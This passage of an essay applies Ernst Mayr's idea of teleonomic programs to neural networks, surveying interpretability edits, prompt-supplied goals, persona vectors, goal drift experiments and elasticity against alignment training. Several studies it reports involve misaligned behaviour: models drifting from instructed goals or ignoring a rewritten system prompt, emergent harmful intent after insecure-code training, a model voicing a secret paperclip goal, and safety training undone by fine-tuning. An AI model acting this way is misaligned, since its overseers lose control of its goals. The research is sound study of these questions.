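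Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead give a policy a high score if it is more likely to result from picking rewards at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for them than from picking a policy at random. In small artificial environments, policies with high scores tended to keep moving instead of staying in one state.

All such measures depend on what the observer chooses to look at. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be any function of its own actions, so measuring a language model's directedness toward the text it outputs would be uninformative. According to a summary by Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural methods also falter when goals are coarse or underspecified. A more basic difficulty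 for Mayr's test is that two programs can behave identically even when only one of them stores the end as a separate item.

### Two programs for one corridor

Two different programs could make an agent go to cell 4 of a five-cell corridor and stay there. The first stores the number 4 and a rule to move right if the current cell is lower than the stored number, move left if it is higher, and otherwise stay. The second stores an action for each cell but no target number. The table shows the second program's actions for a target of 4 and the actions it would need for a target of 2.

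| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 4 | right | right | right | stay | left |
| Target 2 | right | stay | left | left | left |

With the target at 4, the two programs make the same move in every cell, so they score the same on every behavioural measure. They differ in how many changes it takes to redirect them. Moving the target to 2 requires changing one number in the first program and three entries in the second. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, moving the target from 900 to 100 would still require changing only one number in the first program, but 801 entries in the second.

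The first program has both things Mayr required, with the number as the blueprint of the goal and the rule as the instructions for using it. The second has instructions but no separate blueprint. It contains the end in the weak sense that anyone who reads the whole list can work out that the moves converge on cell 4, but in that sense a steel bowl also contains the point where the marble will come to rest. The demanding version of the test, which requires something in the program that specifies the end and that the rest of the program uses, is more interesting to apply to networks.

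A third possibility is that the program stores the rule "go to the red flag" and the agent finds the flag by looking. Moving the flag would then redirect the agent without changing the program, because the program specifies what to look for but not where it is. Mayr's gosling has a program of roughly this kind.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by editing the network. If a small change inside it makes the agent go somewhere else, and the agent still navigates there competently, the network is more like the first or third program than like the list of actions.

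### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini and colleagues made edits of this kind in a maze-solving network with 3.5 million weights, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

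About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, each corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers looked through them and found 11 in which high values marked the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in these 11 with activity recorded in a different maze. The swap changed the agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

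In a simpler experiment, they set a single number in one grid to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers at that stage unchanged. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They didn't have to change its response at each junction along the way, as they would have with a list of actions.

The edits gave only partial control. They worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and even editing all 11 grids was less effective than moving the actual cheese, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the agent less likely to seek it, but adding more had no effect. The activity associated with the corner had an effect only when added, which made the agent more likely to go there.

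The researchers edited the network's activity, which it calculates anew from each picture of the maze, not its weights. The edited number is therefore like the position of the red flag. If the weights code an end here, it is the general end of going to wherever the cheese appears to be, and the experiment is good but indirect evidence that they code it. The pull toward the corner must also come from the weights, since no object marked the corner once the cheese was elsewhere, but Mini and colleagues did not find a set of weights that stores it.

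### Plans in Sokoban and chess

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. One push can ruin a level, because a box in a corner cannot come out. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban well without having been given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They trained probes, simple formulas that predict a fact from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

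Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some levels a longer route that worked replaced an early one that ran into an obstacle. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for its first five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate.

To check that the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the network's activity to favour the long one. The agent took the longer walk in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% after edits of similar size in random directions. Edits meant to change a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

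Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so they changed the agent's means but not its end, which was to get every box onto a target. They showed that the agent represents a path to that end, which is strong evidence of planning, but they did not isolate what makes the agent plan for that end.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found something similar in Leela's network, which they ran without its usual search procedure. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers replaced the network's activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board.

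Replacing the activity for the square where the player's *second* move would land had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity for even the most influential of the 61 squares not otherwise involved was equivalent to reducing it only to about 37%. A probe could also predict the second move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the result to positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and found that the look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

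Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which a middle layer of the network favours the winning move but the final output is a different move. On these puzzles, the network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. In 97% of them, a separate output that estimates the chances of winning rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The winning moves were mostly sacrifices and other forcing moves, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

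So a network can represent how to win and still not act on it, because a separate preference for safe moves can override that representation. This preference presumably helped in most training games. In the corridor program, by contrast, nothing competes with the stored number.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Rhyme offers a simple test of whether language models represent an end before they reach it. In one of Anthropic's examples, the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, already had activity corresponding to possible rhyming words at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. It was therefore not writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. When the researchers suppressed one candidate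 and inserted another at the line break, the model wrote a line that led to the new word.

This matches Mayr's description quite closely, although the end point is only a word. Something that specifies the word exists before the line begins and influences the steps that lead to it. This specification is temporary, since it depends on the first line of each couplet. The weights store a way of choosing a rhyme and writing toward it, rather than the particular end point "rabbit".

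Other models do this less consistently. *What’s the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models that parallel those in Haiku. Ma and Rui, in *Where’s the Plan?*, tested models of more than ten sizes from three families and could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in all three. But replacing that activity showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it. Evidently, a probe can find information that the network does not use in that form.

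*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning. A representation must cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a representation of "accountant" should also make the model write "an" instead of "a". Some models met this standard in simple sentences. When writing couplets, the models tested often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

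### A language agent on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These changes would have affected the performance of a program that had only learned to move toward a particular corner.

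Before the model began to reason about its next step, a probe could recover a rough map of the grid from its activity. Even on the largest grids, the probe's best guess at the goal was on average less than two steps from the true square. The map helped explain the model's mistakes, since about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered one. In those cases the model may have been heading for the goal with a poor idea of where things were.

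The researchers had less success editing the map than reading it. They transplanted activity from a grid with the goal in another place, but replacing one layer's activity at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at those positions or just before the answer. They have therefore not yet shown that the decoded map controls the agent.

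The researchers also put a key in some grids, although there was no door to open. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this learned association was interfering with the end the agent was given in the task.

### Does training make reward the end?

For networks trained by reinforcement learning, another possibility is that the end coded in the weights is reward itself. Alex Turner, who supervised the maze study, argued against this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the usual methods, the reward is a number in the update rule that strengthens whatever computations led to it, which Turner compares to chiseling patterns of thought into the network. The network need not receive that number as an input or represent it at all.

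Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza is a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses the reward without pizza over pizza without the reward. Suppose training in the corridor gives one point for each step spent on cell 4. Training could produce the stored number, the list of actions, or a program that estimates where the points are and goes there. All three earn full reward during training, but only the last represents reward.

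Turner later specified that the essay concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The Atari player DQN, which chooses moves by their estimated future reward, seems a better case for that view, but even its estimates reflect the rewards it received in training. If engineers froze its weights and then stopped awarding points for some move, DQN would keep making it.

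Another post, *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, distinguishes the state that an agent acts to bring about from the measure used to evaluate the agent during learning. Mayr's account makes the same distinction. A warbler's program directs it to a wintering ground, while survival and reproduction determine which programs persist. Nobody expects the program to encode the number of surviving offspring as its end point. Reward corresponds to survival and reproduction, so a network could pass the end-point test without representing reward. It would fail only if it had no representation of the cheese, the targets or whatever else it heads for.

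### Stored ends or many habits?

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that networks store ends in any strong sense. On this view, the weights hold many rules of thumb, each active in certain contexts. Together they produce successful behaviour because training kept the combinations that earned reward. The list of actions in the corridor is a small example.

Some findings fit this view better than the idea of one stored end. In about 5,000 mazes, Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for how far the agent would have to walk. That distance ignores walls, so it should not affect an agent whose single aim is to reach the cheese. The useless key and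 the preference for safe chess moves also fit this view better.

Other findings are hard to explain as fixed reactions. The Sokoban agent's plans improved when it had to stand still, and it solved more levels, whereas a fixed list of responses would not improve with waiting. Changing one number redirected the maze agent through many junctions. Inserting a new rhyme in Haiku changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. In each case, some part of the network's activity specifies a destination or a route, and other parts use it to produce suitable steps.

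The two views are therefore compatible, and these networks are probably best described as having several representations of ends or plans, along with habits that can override them, and the context affects which prevails. Mini and colleagues similarly describe the maze agent as having multiple goals that depend on the context. Such a mixture can still meet Mayr's test, because he never required an organism to have only one program; a warbler migrates, but it also feeds and flees from hawks.

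On the demanding version of the test, there is good evidence that some trained networks form and use representations of an end, but weaker evidence that anyone has found the end in the weights. All the successful edits in these experiments changed the network's activity during a run rather than its weights. An experiment equivalent to replacing the stored 4 with a 2 would change a few weights and find that the agent pursued a different end from then on, with its other skills intact.

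## What if the goal comes from the prompt?

The maze agent heads for the cheese or the corner every time, but a language model has no such fixed destination. The same weights can argue for or against a tax, or play White or Black in a game, depending on the *prompt*, the text that the model receives before it starts to write. If the goal comes from the prompt, the weights apparently don't contain it, and they would fail Mayr's end-point test for most of what people do with language models.

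Opposite goals in different runs don't by themselves rule out a teleonomic program. Two torpedoes from the same factory can head for ships on opposite sides of a battle, and each still has a goal. But each torpedo carries its target setting, and it's less clear that a prompt is part of a language model's program in the same way.

### Goslings and prompts

Mayr's idea of an open program, which takes in further information during an individual's life, seems to fit this case. The gosling's program gives it a tendency to follow a parent, and it learns from experience whom to follow. Mayr thought that open programs control most behaviour in higher animals, and he also found them in invertebrates. A solitary wasp, for example, has to learn where its nest is, and then flies back to a spot that no gene specifies. If getting a goal from outside disqualified a program from being teleonomic, the wasp's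 and the gosling's programs would be disqualified too.

The corridor agent could work like this too. Its program could keep the rule for moving toward a target but read the target from a prompt. The number 4 would then appear nowhere in the program, but the program would still have a place for a target and everything it needs to reach whichever target the prompt gives.

A prompt differs from a gosling's early experience in two ways. One is that a prompt can specify more of the goal. Experience can determine which object a gosling follows, but it can't make the gosling count passing geese instead. A prompt can name the action as well as the object, and add conditions, as in "translate this letter into Polish, but leave out anything about money".

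Imprinting also differs from prompting in that it changes the gosling's brain, so the bird still recognizes its parent the next day. A prompt doesn't change the weights, and the model has no trace of it in the next conversation unless some software supplies the text again. In this respect, weights are more like DNA than like the gosling's brain. Vitale quotes the biologist Max Delbrück, who compared DNA to Aristotle's "unmoved mover" because it creates form and development without changing in the process.

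The wide range of goals a prompt can supply would be a serious problem for the view that the weights are a teleonomic program if the weights contributed nothing to pursuing those goals. A general-purpose computer can run any program, and nobody would say that the machine is directed at an end before a program is loaded. Whether a language model is like that depends on how much of its goal-directed behavior comes from the prompt rather than the weights.

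In a corridor of 1,000 cells, naming a target takes about 10 bits, because 10 binary digits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Listing a move for every cell, with three possible moves in each, takes about 1,585 bits (1,000 × log₂ 3). If the prompt contains only the target, the stored rule supplies the moves, but if the prompt lists every move, the stored program only looks them up, and it would be more accurate to call the prompt the program.

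Most prompts are closer to the 10-bit case. "Win this game as Black" doesn't include how the pieces move or what counts as winning, so the weights have to supply that information. In Mayr's terms, the prompt selects the goal, while the weights supply the instructions and much of the blueprint, since the word "win" is useless to a system with no information about checkmate. The weights contribute much less when a prompt specifies every step of a procedure.

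### Nagel's objection to open programs

Ernest Nagel thought the notion of an open program was obscure. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, explains that Nagel found the intuitive idea clear enough but thought the distinction between open and closed programs was hard or even impossible to apply.

Every program that controls an animal's behaviour takes in something from outside. A gosling uses its eyes both to learn which object is its parent and to avoid walking into a stone. The difficulty is to explain why the sight of the parent should fill in the program when the sight of the stone only affects how the program runs. A natural answer is that the parent determines where the gosling goes from then on, whereas the stone changes only its path.

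This answer is harder to apply to a language model, because the task, the facts needed for it, any corrections and the model's own earlier words are all in a single stream of text. Suppose a user provides a letter that ends with "Please reply by Friday". That sentence is phrased as an instruction, but it is only material to summarize if the user asked for a summary, whereas it sets a task if the user asked for help dealing with the letter. Its role depends on the surrounding text and on the weights.

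In another way, Nagel's objection has less force here than it does for geese. Once a gosling has imprinted, its brain contains inborn and acquired information that is hard to separate. A prompt doesn't alter a model's weights, so researchers know exactly which information was stored and which arrived later. They still don't know which part of the later information specifies an end, but they can investigate by changing one sentence and checking whether the model works toward a different result or only takes a different route to the same one.

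Nagel's main objection to Mayr was more general: nobody can observe the program that controls an organism's behaviour, so our judgements about its goals must have some other basis. Suppes agreed in a *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980). Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Even Nagel's premise is doubtful for neural networks, since researchers have read plans from the activity of a Sokoban agent and changed its route by editing those plans.

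Vitale has a different complaint, that open programs have no counterpart in cybernetics, the field from which Mayr claimed to take the word "program". Vitale cites the biologist François Jacob, who wrote that people can change a computer program at will, while acquired experience cannot alter DNA. Vitale argues that Mayr needed the idea of an open program in order to ignore this difference. But even a route planner seems to be a modest counterpart, since it is useless until someone enters a destination. A language model is a much better one, because its weights stay fixed while it takes on tasks nobody had thought of when it was trained.

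### Three candidates for the program

If the goal comes from the prompt, there are at least three candidates for the program: the weights, the weights together with the prompt, and the character the model is playing.

An advantage of locating the goal in the weights is that they last and training shaped them. But any goal they store must then be very general, such as carrying out whatever task the text sets. Carrying out requests is still a specific tendency, which a model can show in some settings and not in others, so this goal is not quite empty, even though it seems to fit anything the model does. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the text as if the request were part of a programmer's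 notebook file.

If the program is the weights together with the prompt, the goal is usually easy to find because it is written in the prompt. It also exists before the run, as the storage test requires. The shaping test is harder to pass, because a user has only just written the prompt and no process has adjusted it according to results. The lenient reading of Mayr does not require this shaping. But such a program is short-lived, since each new message changes it, and two people using the same weights with different prompts are running different programs.

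The character is a less obvious candidate. A prompt can lead a model to write as a patient teacher or a pirate, and the character's goals then seem to guide the text. The weights and the prompt would together produce a temporary state inside the network that stores those goals. This state would resemble the somatic program that controls the turkey's display. The proposal only makes sense if characters exist as identifiable internal states and aren't just a convenient way to describe the text.

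### Finding characters inside a network

A *persona vector* is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes extracting one by taking the average activity in responses that show the trait and subtracting the average in responses that don't. If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector is (2, 0). Real vectors contain thousands of numbers. Adding the vector to the network's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

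In 2025, Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for a tendency to make things up, according to a summary by Marks and colleagues. Both prompts and further training could activate these vectors. The same internal state can therefore come from a prompt or from a change to the model's weights, which is some reason to treat the character as a separate candidate.

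In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which all have public weights. For each of 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost, they wrote five instructions and combined each with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They discarded responses that didn't fit the role, averaged the network's activity over the rest, and looked for the directions in which the roles differed most.

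Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. The most important direction was very similar in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. When the models had no role to play, their activity fell almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average activity for all the roles from this default activity.

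A model's position on the axis influences its character and doesn't merely correlate with it. When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After they shifted its activity away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

Much of this structure seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues also shifted the activity of two models that had only been pretrained, and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". Shifting them toward the Assistant end produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious purposes. Later training apparently built the default character from human types that the network could already represent.

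These states depend heavily on the prompt. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. The directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity when the models answered ordinary users. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest relates to the subject and wording of the response.

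These experiments are good evidence that characters exist as internal states, but weaker evidence that those states store ends. "Methodical" describes a way of working, and an evaluator can evaluate almost anything. The researchers found something closer to a temperament than to a stored end like a warbler's wintering ground. The default character's most obvious end, being helpful, also leaves the goal as open as the weights did, because the user still has to say what help is needed.

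### Many characters or one?

A model that has only been pretrained has no default character of this kind. It continues whatever text it receives, and the people in that text may want incompatible things. Marks and colleagues had a pretrained model continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. The model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, it needed some representation of both people's aims, but there's no reason to think the model wanted either to get the job.

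Marks and colleagues say the usual view is that a pretrained model has no goals. It simulates characters that have goals, much as the laws of physics govern people without having goals themselves. The weights would then be an open program in such a wide sense that they resemble the general-purpose computer, except that they already contain much information about what different characters would do.

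The reply is that later training favours one character. In Marks and colleagues' version of this idea, the *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the system behaves. Each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

This explains some puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. The two behaviours have little in common, except that a malicious character might do both. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because a helpful character would also write it if asked.

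If the persona selection model is right, the weights of a trained assistant do store some ends, because they give a character preferences that aren't in the prompt. Marks and colleagues tested this with an unfinished text in which a *user* was about to report the result of a coin flip. One result would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to prefer, and the other a harmful task it tends to avoid. In one example, the model assigned a probability of 88% to the result leading to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The preference appeared across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and which side of the coin went with each. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave the two results about equal probability, so later training had added a preference that affected the model's predictions even when it wasn't writing as the Assistant.

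Some goals that a character brings with it do not come from later training. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with a goal of making paperclips, which the prompt had not mentioned. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had encouraged this goal. The weights contained the goal in some form, so it would pass the storage test. It would fail the shaping test, because it was apparently there as part of a familiar kind of character and not because reaching it had ever been rewarded.

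Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's ends are the only ones in a trained model. Others are possible in principle, since networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning can become excellent at chess without human characters to imitate. A trained language model might also acquire a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, for example, the mechanism could switch to whichever character was likely to hold a particular user's attention. Even if none of the characters had engagement as a goal, the weights that choose between them would have that end, and someone who studied only the characters would miss it.

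## Would a teleonomic network have stable goals?

Even if running a trained network is a teleonomic process, we need a reason to link teleonomy with stable goals before concluding that the network will keep its goals, as a migrating salmon does. Stability might follow from the definition of a teleonomic process. It might be a regular feature of the teleonomic things people have already studied, all of which are organisms. Or it might come from a cause that organisms and networks share, such as a long history of selection.

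### From classification to prediction

Mayr's definition applies to a process that someone already sees as goal-directed, and attributes its direction to a program. It doesn't specify how long the process will keep the same goal. Young salmon swim down to the sea and return upstream years later with the same DNA, so one unchanged program can direct an animal to different places at different times. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it for another, yet most theorists count deliberate human behaviour as goal-directed. The definition supports only the prediction that the end point will stay the same if the program contains it and doesn't change. This prediction is of little use for a language model that gets its goal from a prompt.

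We could use the record of organisms to make predictions about networks only if teleonomic processes formed a *natural kind*, a class whose members share enough underlying features that what is true of some is probably true of the rest. Gold is a natural kind, so a chemist who has melted one pure sample knows the temperature at which the next will melt. Okasha doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. We can understand how a tadpole becomes a frog, for example, without learning anything about how a salmon finds its home stream. If we can't generalize between these processes in organisms, generalizing from organisms to software is even riskier.

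Organisms also eat, grow old and die, and nobody would expect a network to do the same. Anyone who expects a network to share organisms' stable goals but not their ageing needs a reason to think that a program makes those goals stable. If the record of teleonomic systems includes Mayr's torpedo, it also includes a system whose target a technician can reset before launch.

A shared cause could supply the missing reason to expect stable goals. A warbler that lost interest in migrating halfway across the sea would probably leave no offspring, so selection has favoured warblers that keep going. But selection favours stability only where it increases fitness. In a passage copied to the mailing list Darwin-L (1993), Mayr argued that a program can increase fitness by producing instant, correct reactions to food, enemies and mates, or by letting an animal learn and improve its reactions. Selection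 can therefore produce either fixed or changeable behaviour.

For a network, this route depends on what its training rewarded. When reinforcement learning scores the result of a long task, attempts in which the model strays from the task usually score badly, and training makes them rarer. This is a reason to expect the network to pursue a goal steadily during similar tasks, but not to expect its goals to survive further training, because gradient descent follows the current loss even if earlier training pushed the weights the other way.

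"Stable" can mean at least three things: that the weights stay the same, that the goal stays the same during a long run, or that the goal survives further training. Frozen weights are trivially stable in the first sense, but this doesn't show whether the network's goals are stable. Researchers have tested the other two kinds of stability.

### Keeping to a goal during a run

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, a standing instruction given at the start of the run, they told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. During 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal but never directly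 ordered it to switch.

The main drift score compares each run with one in which nobody applied pressure:

goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If a model puts 90% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 50% with it, the score is 0.4. The researchers count a negative result as zero. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was maximizing profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was minimizing emissions. Telling the model that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the competing one nearly eliminated the drift.

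In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had profit phases of 64 steps, although it sometimes failed to sell ones it already held. All four models drifted more by failing to sell than by buying.

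Arike and colleagues tested whether the models were losing track of an instruction that was far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the original messages sent to the model but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, apparently because the models were continuing the pattern in the text. Few of the correlations behind this explanation were statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

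If the program is the weights together with the prompt, this kind of drift can be interpreted simply as the model's output continually changing the program. A language model's earlier actions can influence its later ones in much the same way as an instruction from its user, whereas a migrating bird's wingbeats don't add instructions to its genome.

Newer models drift much less on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the profit test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a strongly worded prompt. All the models except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 steps.

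The same models were less reliable when they inherited another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, in which it drifted from its goal, and then gave the whole record to a newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a second simulation, where the agents had to prioritize patients in an emergency room, nearly all the models recovered after a handover, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

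A goal can also last too long. In another experiment, a model pursued profits for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions and left the rest of the text unchanged. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. Judged by their behaviour, their goal was very stable, but the stability seems to have come from the record of their earlier actions, since the instruction that set the goal was gone.

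### When trained values compete with the prompt

These experiments tested goals that came from a prompt. Goals stored in the weights might be more stable, and some indirect evidence suggests they are. Arike and colleagues found that their emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers commonly train models to show. For example, an email saying that the fund could help pensioners influenced the models more than a blunt demand did.

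In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly by giving coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Comments in the code argued against the rule. When the rule favoured efficiency, GPT-5 mini never broke it on the first task but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency, the model drifted little.

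GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy and rarely away from it. The most likely explanation is that training had given both models a preference for security and privacy, and the comments gave them a reason to act on it. If so, what looks to the user like an unstable goal is partly the effect of a stable preference. But Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure, so the direction depends on the model. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, and did not establish where the preferences came from.

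### Runs of a thousand calls

Agents now work for much longer than they did in the investment simulation. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built three-dimensional browser games from written specifications. A typical build took several hours and about a thousand calls to the model, and the software condensed the agent's working text several times. The researchers divided each run into quarters, sampled actions from each quarter, and had a language model judge whether each action still served the task.

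It judged that 100% of GPT-6 Astra's actions did, along with 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 broke rules about how to work, such as an instruction to plan before writing any code. Excluding those lapses, it scored 99.3%. On the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% toward the end. Nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, and it usually involved additions approved after the agent made its plan. One would hope to see a goal-directed process change its plan in this way while keeping its goal.

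This study shows that long runs don't by themselves make current models lose their goals, but nobody tried to talk the agents into building something else, so it didn't test whether the goals would survive pressure. Earlier models were less dependable even without such pressure. *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, found that every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), these failures weren't clearly connected to how full the model's memory was, and performance varied greatly between runs instead of declining smoothly.

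The improvement would follow from the shared-cause argument if developers now train models on longer tasks. But it supports the argument only weakly, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, and none of these studies isolated the effect of training on long tasks.

### Returning to pretrained behaviour

The third kind of stability is stability under further training of a finished model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that models are *elastic*, meaning that after further training they tend to return to the behaviour they acquired in pretraining.

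Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a tool for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so training on several collections of text is like compressing them all with one method. Adding a small new collection changes the method slightly, and it then compresses the old collections less well. They derive that the loss of compression is inversely proportional to a collection's size, and compare this to two springs joined end to end. If one spring is 1,000 times stiffer than the other, a pull that stretches the weak spring by 10 centimetres stretches the stiff one by only 0.01 centimetres. Pretraining text is the stiff spring because there is far more of it than of the examples developers use to make a model helpful and safe.

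The theorem assumes that the model has been fitted to all the collections together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice, developers train on one collection after another. Because the theorem alone can't show how a real model will respond to the last collection, Ji and colleagues also ran experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained small Llama models on a set of examples in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained later copies to imitate earlier ones, and earlier copies to imitate later ones. In all 27 comparisons, imitating an earlier copy gave a lower loss than imitating a later one. With one model and dataset, for example, the losses were 0.159 and 0.202. Some of the differences were tiny, and the two directions used different texts. Since some texts are easier to predict than others, the lower loss may not be due entirely to a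 pull toward pretraining.

The second experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was faster in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

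*Elasticity* is a kind of stability, but it hardly preserves a goal, since a model that has only been pretrained has no default character. If further training pulls a model back toward its pretrained state, it weakens the goals the assistant acquired after pretraining. A later paper, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), adds that the pull is strongest when the new examples differ most from what the model would have predicted.

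### Narrow training, broad changes

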